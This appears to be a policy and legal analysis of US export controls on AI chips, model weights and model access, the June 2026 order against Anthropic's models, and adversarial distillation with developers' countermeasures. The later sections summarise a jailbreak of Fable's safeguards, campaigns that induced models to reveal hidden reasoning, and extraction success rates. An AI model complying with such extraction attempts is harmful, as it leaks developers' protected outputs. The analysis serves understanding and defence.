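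It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each covered customer or to all of an operator's covered customers combined. A cloud company might rent 20 H100s to each of 50 Chinese-owned customers. Each customer is far below the threshold, but together they rent 1,000 chips, so the company would need a licence if the threshold applied to the combined total.

BIS's explanation of the rule supports either reading. The summary refers to data centres that supply large volumes of computing to "companies" with headquarters in the listed places, while the background section refers to access for "an entity" there. The singular is weak evidence, because legal drafters often use it to include the plural. Counting each customer separately fits the rule's purpose better, because 50 unrelated businesses with 20 chips each can't train a frontier model. But an operator would presumably have to combine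 customers that share an owner; otherwise a developer could split its rental among several subsidiaries.

A cautious operator will count them all together until BIS clarifies the point, because it would struggle to claim that it didn't know about its own rentals. Morrison Foerster sees the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for industry to raise in its comments. Companies would normally also ask BIS what a rule means, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of this one. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, as saying they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

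### Data centres in the United States

BIS says that the control applies to data centres "wherever located", but it does not cover those in the United States. Under section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence only for exports, reexports and in-country transfers, which take place within a foreign country, so it does not need one to deliver a chip to a data centre in Virginia. BIS's summary likewise refers to "overseas data centers".

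A Beijing developer can therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under this section, whereas the same contract in Norway would require one. The controls on weapons and military intelligence still apply in both places. One argument for the difference is again that US authorities have more power over companies at home. But they can't use that power if they never learn who the customer is, and the 2024 proposal on customer checks would have helped them find out.

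The rule is less clear when a cloud company links a US site to a foreign one. If a covered customer rents 600 H100s in Virginia and 300 in Ireland, the Irish chips alone are well below the threshold. Whether the company must add the Virginia chips depends on whether a US facility can be one of the "linked data centres". A company in this position should ask BIS before it orders more chips for Ireland.

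### Chips already abroad

Many of the relevant chips left the United States years ago. Section 744.24 also applies when the owner or operator of a foreign data centre puts them to a new use, even if it had no part in the original export. If an operator in Oslo bought 800 H100s in 2025 for Norwegian customers and now wants to rent them all to a Beijing developer, it needs a licence first. BIS regards the change of use as an in-country transfer, even though the operator neither sells nor moves the chips.

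An operator might challenge this in court. It could argue that it is still the end user, that the chips' use has not changed, and that BIS said for 17 years that renting out computing is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act also helps the operator's case, because the operator could ask why Congress would need to grant a power that BIS already has. BIS could answer that the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer has long included a change in end use, and that Congress often writes bills to confirm existing powers.

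BIS probably has the advantage in such a case. The export control statute exempts BIS decisions from most of the usual judicial review, so the operator would have to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its authority. FedEx made a similar argument about strict liability and lost.

Operators that were already providing more than the threshold amount to covered customers before 19 November must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, if they want to continue. Applying by that date is not enough. Under a 1995 executive order, the government can take up to 90 days to decide a licence application or refer it to the President. An operator that spends December working out who owns its customers could therefore miss the deadline even if BIS keeps to its own time limit.

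BIS says operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". It may have chosen this unusual sanction because an operator that continues an old contract has not changed anything, and so has arguably not made a transfer. BIS can still make it hard for that operator to get more chips, which is a serious threat to a business that has to replace its hardware every few years.

### Who has to apply

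For new shipments, the duty falls on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips. For chips already in place, BIS names the owner, the data centre operator "or other party making the transfer".

| Party | When it needs a licence |
|---|---|
| Chip seller or distributor | Before shipping chips that it knows will go to a data centre serving covered customers above the threshold |
| Owner of the servers | Before putting chips already abroad to such a use, if it decides who uses them |
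| Data centre operator | Before starting to provide such computing, if it makes the deal with the customer |
| Tenant that rents servers and resells computing time | Before taking on covered customers above the threshold |
| Covered customer | Normally never for renting alone, since it transfers nothing |

BIS does not give either the owner or the operator primary responsibility for obtaining a licence. If one company owns the building, another owns the servers and a third sells computing time, the seller is the most natural applicant because it chooses the customers. But if the other two learn that it is serving a covered customer without a required licence, they could violate the general prohibition on dealing in items involved in a violation by continuing to house or maintain the servers.

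The sensible solution is to settle the question in the contract. The owner of the servers can require the company that sells computing time to disclose its large customers, get written consent before taking on a covered one, and apply for any licence. A lender that has accepted the servers as collateral may want the same promises, because a dispute with BIS could make the servers hard to sell.

The customer does have to supply information about its owners, and can break the law by lying about them. If an operator needs a licence to serve the customer, the customer is not the applicant but still has to wait for BIS's decision and risk a refusal.

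US-owned operators also have this duty. For example, a US company's data centre in Johor may be able to receive chips if it sends monthly reports to BIS, but it still needs a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Beijing developer.

### Model outputs and recommender systems

When a model developer serves a Chinese-owned customer from a data centre in Ireland, the customer receives text but does not control any chips. It matters a good deal to developers whether this still counts as providing computing.

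BIS's phrase "direct or indirect access" to computing power, "to or for" a covered company, is broad enough to include selling a model's outputs, since the chips run the model for the customer. But the customer can't decide what the chips do or use them to train its own model. BIS has also long held that using hosted software is not an export, and Wiley concludes that the November rule narrows that position without overturning it entirely. Ordinary sales of outputs probably don't count, but the wording is loose enough that a developer with very large Chinese-owned customers should get legal advice.

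Most customers will use too little compute for the rule to apply anyway. To reach the threshold, a customer would have to keep the equivalent of 758 H100s busy, which is far more than most businesses need. Arrangements that resemble renting are riskier, such as when a developer reserves 1,000 chips for one customer or lets the customer train a private version of the model on them.

BIS has made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show each user. It gives online retailers and social media companies as examples, and says these functions do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could benefit greatly.

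Operators have difficulty checking what a customer does, because the same chips can recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night. An infrastructure provider usually can't see what its customers compute, and often promises not to look. It can get some clues from electricity use and network traffic. The load from serving recommendations follows users' waking hours, while training keeps all the chips busy around the clock. But companies also train their recommender systems, and from outside that looks much like training a language model.

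An operator will probably have to rely on a written assurance from the customer, backed by a right to carry out inspections and end the contract. If the operator's only large covered customer runs a recommender system, the operator presumably needs no licence and can disregard the February deadline, but it would be wise to collect the evidence before then.

### Approval in advance

A data centre that expects many deliveries may prefer to get approval once instead of having its suppliers apply for a licence each time. BIS has long run a Validated End User programme, which lets suppliers send specified items to approved companies without individual licences. In October 2024 it opened the programme to data centres. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that a data centre must meet strict conditions, including physical security and cybersecurity standards,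 before exporters can ship to it under a general authorisation. Applicants must also give BIS details of their owners and customers and accept inspections by US officials.

The programme moves most of the work from the chip seller to the operator, which is reasonable because the operator knows more about its own customers and security. But the programme favours large operators, which can spread the cost of applying over many shipments.

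It is not entirely clear whether data centres can still use the programme. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has now rescinded, replaced the data centre version with two others, a "universal" authorisation for companies from the United States and close allies and a "national" one for companies from most other countries. The original version came from a separate rule, so it probably survives or has come back into force. But the November rule also amends Part 748 of the EAR, which contains the programme, so an operator should check the current text before relying on an approval. It also shouldn't assume that approval to receive chips lets it rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to covered customers.

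BIS still uses recipient approval, but in a different form. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that in July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, a group of favoured partners. Only entities there that BIS has approved get better access to advanced chips.

### The dispute over past deployments

The rule also matters for rentals from before November 2026. Morrison Foerster writes that it contains "significant but contestable" assertions by BIS about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access.

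In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters test's licence requirement for the more powerful chips to a different part of the EAR. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the rule that May, some companies wondered whether the requirement still applied. BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that the requirement had remained in force throughout.

The May 2026 guidance included some relief for data centres. Until further notice, it does not require "bona fide" operators that otherwise comply with the EAR to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips. Without this assurance, an operator that learned its chips had arrived without a required licence could be committing a new violation by continuing to run them.

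Law firms described the relief somewhat differently. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* says it covers data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* calls it limited and temporary, and adds that BIS's reference to voluntary self-disclosure may signal more enforcement. Both accounts leave operators uncertain, because it is unclear how a company that received chips without a required licence is "otherwise" complying.

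Whether a supplier needs a licence to export chips that will be rented out may depend largely on how the word "for" is read. BIS states in the November rule that exporting advanced chips "for" entities headquartered in China already requires a licence. If an Indonesian company bought 2,000 chips in 2025 solely to house them for one Shanghai developer, BIS could argue that the chips were for the developer all along and that the supplier needed a licence.

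The operator's lawyers would reply that the chips were for the Indonesian company, which owned and ran them, and that under BIS's published opinions, renting out computing was not an export. Wiley's account supports them, stating that before November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the chips would require a licence. BIS also calls the November control "new" and a "logical extension" of existing ones, which suggests the law did not already require it.

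The operator's argument looks stronger for an ordinary cloud service with many customers than for a cluster built for a single Chinese tenant. With a single tenant, the supplier may have known exactly who would use every chip, and the Indonesian company might have done little more than hold title to the chips.

Operators with old contracts have to take a position on this before February. To get a licence to continue, they must tell BIS what they have been providing and to whom, and BIS could later use that information as evidence that the original shipments were illegal.

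## Model developers as exporters: controls on model weights and model access

A US developer that trains a model in Virginia and sells access to it in Oslo ships no chips, so hardware licensing rules mostly don't apply to it. Export law could still apply if the government treated the model's weights as a controlled item, or treated a foreigner's use of the model as an export. The government put weights on the control list in January 2025 but never enforced the control. In June 2026, it issued an order, which lasted 18 days, requiring one developer, Anthropic, to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models.

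### The 2025 control on weights

Anyone who has a model's weights and enough chips can run the model where its developer can't monitor it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the AI Diffusion Rule, adds that weights are valuable because they are hard to reproduce. Model designs are often public, or rivals can work them out, but producing good weights requires an expensive training run. The bureau saw some risk of theft even when the recipient was a trustworthy company in an allied country.

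The rule therefore added an entry to the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the entry covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. A cluster of 10,000 H100s working at 40 per cent of its top 16-bit speed would need almost ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations. By the usual rule of thumb, training DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth as many.

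Open weights fell outside the entry because the EAR generally don't cover published software and technology. BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since controlling them would achieve little. This exemption was defined in training operations too, so if matching the best open model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ needed no licence. Developers could make this judgement themselves or ask BIS to confirm it. But they can't look up how many operations it takes to match a given model, and the number falls as training methods improve. The exemption also let a Chinese developer loosen the US control by publishing a stronger open model.

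A developer needed a licence to send controlled weights anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied a presumption of refusal if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Norway and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in those places could use a licence exception to store weights abroad if the site met strict security standards, though not in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). BIS required, for example, that the operator keep the weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave them. If a connection was fast enough to leak the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive replies. For a one-terabyte model, that threshold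 is about 63 kilobytes per second.

The control also reached foreign developers. A French company that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips in Paris would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. If a cloud company helped train such a model for a customer headquartered outside the 19 favoured places, BIS expected it to ask whether the customer meant to export the model.

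The rule's guidelines for approved data centres, however, expressly allowed selling access to a model through an API, so an insurer in Oslo could have kept using a US model.

In May 2025, two days before developers had to start complying, BIS publicly promised not to enforce the rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned exporters that the government has five years to bring an export control case, so a later administration could in theory pursue transfers made while the rule was in effect but not enforced. BIS removed 4E091, the control on model weights, when it rescinded the rule in November 2026. A case over old transfers of weights now seems unlikely, since a developer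 could point to the government's promise.

### Foreign customers and foreign staff

Serving a model to users abroad has generally not counted as an export because the weights stay where they are. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and notes that all three were still on the agency's website in June 2026.

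A developer can export technology without sending it abroad. Under the EAR's "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Suppose an Indian engineer on a temporary visa opens a controlled design file in San Francisco. Her employer needs a licence if it would need one to send the file to India. If she had a green card, her employer wouldn't need a licence, because lawful permanent residents aren't foreign persons under the EAR.

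Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces the meaning of the difficult word "release" to a 2016 rule, in which BIS explained that a release has to reveal the technology and that potential access alone is not enough. Giving an engineer direct access to a model's weights is probably a release because she can see them, whereas a customer who chats with the model doesn't see its weights or source code. Even then, the engineer's employer needs a licence only if a control on the weights applies to her country. The 2025 rule exempted permanent employees of companies from the 19 favoured places, so US developers could have kept most of their foreign researchers at work without applying for licences.

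### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letters are private, and a public rule often follows.

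On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive covering its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with added safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could have access to the models, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by News Times.

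According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not tell foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script was sending Fable a message every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m., just over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). It was prompted by a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), the former White House adviser David Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and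 that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had turned up only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic also said that the government had presented its evidence only verbally, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge who was right.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it dropped the requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as crediting Anthropic with a commitment to work with the government on protocols and releases. Fable stayed offline until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls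 on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The Commerce Department's authority for all this is doubtful. Mayer Brown identifies two legal bases in the letter: a power in the export control statute to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and an EAR provision on military-intelligence users that covers a fixed list of countries. Neither obviously supports a ban on all foreigners worldwide, and both require an export.

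The government could argue that some of a model's answers are controlled technology, because the EAR's definition of technology includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. Rozenshtein finds this plausible for answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. But the letter restricted the models rather than particular answers, and it did not identify the other controlled items. The argument might justify blocking some requests, but it is a poor reason to block ordinary uses, such as an insurer in Oslo summarising medical reports.

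One could also argue that access amounts to a release because customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review disputes this by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the EAR don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

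The control on weights, 4E091, was still legally in effect in June, so the department could have announced that it would start enforcing it. But officials were worried about foreign customers using Fable through Anthropic's service, and enforcing the control would not have prevented that.

### A general rule or a letter to one company

A letter is much faster than a rule. BIS spent about a year studying the diffusion rule with other agencies and then gave companies four months to prepare, while the Anthropic letter took effect within hours. The letter also skipped the usual consultation. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said at a House hearing in July that such letters don't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications go through (S&P Global, 2026).

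If a model gives an attacker dangerous new abilities, four months' notice is far too long, so there is a good case for some emergency power. But the only tool available in June was too crude. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States lacks a standard process for assessing such risks and proportionate remedies for them. A White House official gave a different explanation, telling Politico that officials had first begged the company "for hours" to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

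A rule with a threshold applies equally to competitors, and developers can work out in advance whether it covers them, though it may restrict harmless models along with dangerous ones. Anthropic's rivals kept selling models that, by Anthropic's account, could find the same flaws, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict them. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon at the time, so some observers suspected a grudge. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said it was based on a risk evaluation. The government could have dispelled much of the suspicion by publishing the test that Fable had failed and applying it to everyone.

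Letters are also harder to challenge than rules. Companies can comment on an interim rule, and Congress can overturn it under the Congressional Review Act. According to GAO, the act exempts rules addressed to one identified company and its particular circumstances, which probably covers most is-informed letters. The company that receives a letter can sue, but it would be suing the agency whose permission it needs, and its customers may never find out that the letter exists. Anthropic announced the order the same day, and Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review. A week later Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike the order down. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, which probably left the court with little to decide, so it is still unsettled whether access is an export.

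### What a US developer has to do now

Since November 2026, a developer that trains a model in Virginia and serves customers abroad has not needed a licence on the sole ground that the model is advanced. It can publish the weights, or copy them to its own servers in Ireland, without applying to BIS. The EAR's general controls still cover weights that it keeps closed, so it can't give them to a military-intelligence user in China or knowingly support a weapons programme. Few developers would want to sell a copy to an ordinary Chinese company that is on no restricted list, but such a sale apparently no longer requires a licence, even though shipping that company a single H200 chip does.

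The developer can sell access to foreign customers, but the separate rule on computing applies if it serves very large Chinese-owned customers from data centres abroad. It also has to check customers against US sanctions, which the Treasury administers under other laws. Harvard Law Review notes that the sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. Model weights no longer have their own entry on the control list, but the developer still needs to find out whether its foreign staff handle any technology that remains on it.

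Beyond these duties, an executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Developers would be unwise to ignore it. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that path. On 26 June another developer, at the government's request, gave its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could eventually publish technical criteria using 0Y521, a temporary category for items that have no entry of their own yet, so that developers would know before release which models worry the government.

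Until then, a developer has to allow for another letter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic might have kept Fable running for Americans in June. But a developer rarely knows who its users are, so it would have to rely on its business customers to identify them. A hospital in Ohio would need to tell its AI supplier which of its nurses were citizens or had green cards. The insurer in Oslo would lose access even with these controls.

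## How distillation works and what model developers do to stop it

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and still lose part of their value, because anyone who collects enough of the model's answers can train another model on them. In this process, called distillation, the original model is the teacher and the new one is the student. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes distillation as a cheap way to move skills from a large model to a small one. Developers routinely distill their own models to offer versions that cost less to run.

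### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. In the classic form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set out in 2015, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher's score for token i is z_i, the probability is:

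p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the "temperature". At T = 1 these are the teacher's ordinary probabilities. A higher T evens them out, so that differences among the unlikely tokens count for more. The student's probabilities, q_i, come from its own scores in the same way. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

L = α × (−log q_c) + (1 − α) × T² × Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

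The first term penalises the student for giving a low probability to the correct token, c, and uses T = 1. The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly and grows as they differ more. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms, and the factor T² keeps the second from shrinking as the temperature rises.

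Suppose a claims note begins "The patient was admitted to the". The teacher gives "hospital" a probability of 80 per cent, "ward" 12, "clinic" 5 and everything else 3. The student gives them 50, 30, 10 and 10. At T = 1 the divergence is about 0.20, and training on this one comparison can move all of the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

### Learning from text

A paid service normally returns text and not the full set of probabilities. A company distilling through such a service collects prompts (x) and the teacher's answers (y), and trains the student to reduce a simpler loss:

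L = − Σ_(x,y) Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

At each position t, the student pays a penalty if it gave a low probability to the token that the teacher actually wrote, given the prompt and the answer so far. This is how developers train models on human writing too. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Where the customer can see that reasoning (r), the student learns to produce r from the prompt and then y from the prompt and r together:

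L = − Σ_(x,r,y) [log q(r | x) + log q(y | x, r)]

The student now receives only one choice at each position. In the example, it receives "hospital" four times out of five and "clinic" once in twenty, so it needs many samples to learn what the probabilities would have shown in a single sample. With unlimited samples, the text-only loss has the same minimum as the divergence at T = 1, since the two then differ only by a constant. The distiller therefore mostly loses efficiency and can compensate with more queries. Hiding the reasoning hurts the distiller more, because extra answers don't reveal the steps behind them.

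When DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, it showed how much distillation can achieve with a modest number of examples. It trained several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's full reasoning. One of these models, built on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems. The same base model scored 47.0 per cent when DeepSeek instead trained it by large-scale reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for correct answers). DeepSeek owned R1, so no other developer's terms prohibited it from training on R1's outputs.

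Some of what developers call distillation doesn't fit these formulas. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Anthropic's model Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. A student trained this way learns to earn higher grades without imitating Claude's writing.

### Why a single query shows little

Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. A bank might send the same prompt, but Anthropic becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

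High volume alone doesn't show that a customer is distilling a model. An insurer that runs every medical report through one template also sends thousands of nearly identical prompts, but they probably come from a single account belonging to a known business, and they concern insurance claims. A firm that tests AI models is harder to tell apart from a distiller, since it also sends difficult problems across many subjects and stores the answers. The two differ in what they do with the answers afterwards, on computers the developer can't see.

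The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this dual use makes it hard to block abuse without discouraging legitimate customers, some of whom have permission to distil. Fortune (2026) presented Anthropic's first accusations as part of a dispute over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

### What the developers have disclosed

In February 2026 OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). OpenAI cited accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. The same month, Google's threat analysts described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the reasoning of its Gemini model.

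In a much more detailed disclosure later that month, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three companies sought similar capabilities, mainly coding, the use of software tools and reasoning over many steps.

Anthropic linked the accounts to the laboratories using IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched details in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's public product plans. Anthropic found that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved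 nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The next set of figures was far larger. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, the company listed these campaigns:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
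| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of setting up a shell company that resold access to American models.

These counts don't measure training data. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot quietly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's replies as its own model's. It saved some, but perhaps not all, of these exchanges for training. The practice also harmed the customers, who thought they were dealing with Moonshot and whose forwarded requests contained confidential information.

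OpenAI described a smaller operation at the end of September. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), the company noticed low-level activity on 1 July and saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of four per user, which would attract no attention in any one account. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation. It blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity, but said it wasn't clear whether all of it was related. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI said the operators had induced its models to reproduce reasoning that customers aren't supposed to see, and stressed that nobody had broken its encryption or got into stored conversations.

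### Checking identities and linking accounts

For national security reasons, Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. To enforce this policy, it has to find out who its customers are. In February it tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most. It can now also require proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts whose holders don't provide it.

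Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published a figure for how much identity checks alone reduce distillation. These checks establish who opened an account, but the developer needs to know who receives the answers. They also put off honest customers. The AI policy researcher Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that American developers have had mixed success in detecting misuse in general, and that they must weigh prevention against easy access to their products.

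A single account may show little sign of distillation, so developers also look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic uses classifiers (models trained to sort traffic into categories) and looks for shared payment methods, synchronised timing and similar prompts. It tries to link a group of accounts to one organisation before acting, so that it can ban them together. Semafor reports that OpenAI combines machine learning with human review, and quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that solving the problem is ultimately "a technical question".

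The developers also share their findings. OpenAI shared information about the July operation with the Frontier Model Forum, and Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes cooperation between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Sharing helps because a group of accounts that looks ordinary to one developer may already be known to another. However, if one developer wrongly flags an honest company, others could come to suspect it too.

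*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began. But the number of bans is a poor measure of how much data got out. Anthropic has found that new accounts replace banned ones, and when it shut down one group of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic moved to another group. The exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek rose from 150,000 in the February disclosure to 12.1 million in two weeks of July. Better detection may explain some of that increase, but it's hard to see any sign in these figures that bans alone were working.

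### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI now focus on protecting the most valuable part of the output, the model's full reasoning, which they either summarize for customers or hide.

许 describes an Anthropic experiment in which a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A student trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a gap in the same direction on coding and defensive security tasks.

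A score of 71.8 per cent is still high, so summaries remain quite useful to a distiller. The 8.6-point gap measures the value of seeing the full reasoning. Measuring the value of distillation as a whole would require the student's score before any of this training.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes how the company protects its models' hidden reasoning by combining changes to training with safeguards on individual requests and investigations of whole campaigns. One safeguard checks whether the instructions a model sends to outside software contain its reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) notes that these are averages. They also cover only attacks that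 OpenAI's testers thought to try. At a success rate of 0.2 per cent, a million similar attempts would still yield 2,000 successes if nobody stopped them, so OpenAI also needs to detect campaigns.

Anthropic runs a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. According to 许, it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests. A software firm that sends 50,000 legitimate requests a day could have up to 50 of them blocked, and probably more if its work involves asking for detailed explanations. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, and it sets tighter usage limits for accounts that repeatedly send such requests. The charge makes repeated extraction attempts expensive, but honest customers also pay it when the classifier blocks their requests by mistake.

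When developers hide a model's reasoning, customers also lose a way of supervising it. O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to follow what an AI agent is doing, since it often shows the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. This matters more to a company that lets an agent change its database than to one that only wants a report summarised. A summary of the reasoning may be good enough for many purposes, but the company then depends on the developer to include anything that would have worried the company.

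### Preserved thinking

During a long task, a model has to refer to its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's service therefore returns that reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted blocks, which the software sends back with the next message. Under a safeguard called preserved thinking, each block works only with the conversation that produced it. If someone has changed an earlier message, the system's instructions or the list of tools, the model can't use the reasoning that followed.

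Anthropic first applied this safeguard to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, on models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. With Fable 5.2, it applies to all accounts. Fable 5.2's blocks also work only in the account that produced them or a linked account, according to Anthropic's developer guide. OpenAI has a similar safeguard, which drops the later reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message.

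This can inconvenience developers who have never distilled anything. Suppose the software firm that supplies the Oslo insurer deletes a patient's name from an earlier message to protect her privacy. The reasoning that followed no longer matches the conversation. Depending on the circumstances, the service either refuses the request with an error or drops the reasoning, and Claude answers without it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that the company doesn't bill for dropped blocks but acknowledges that losing them has a downside. The same thing can happen when the software switches between models partway through a task. The firm may have to rewrite part of its product, even if it buys Claude through a cloud company. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the model's page in Amazon's cloud catalogue, describes the same restriction. In partial compensation, leaving conversations unchanged lets the service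 reuse earlier computation, which makes replies faster and cheaper.

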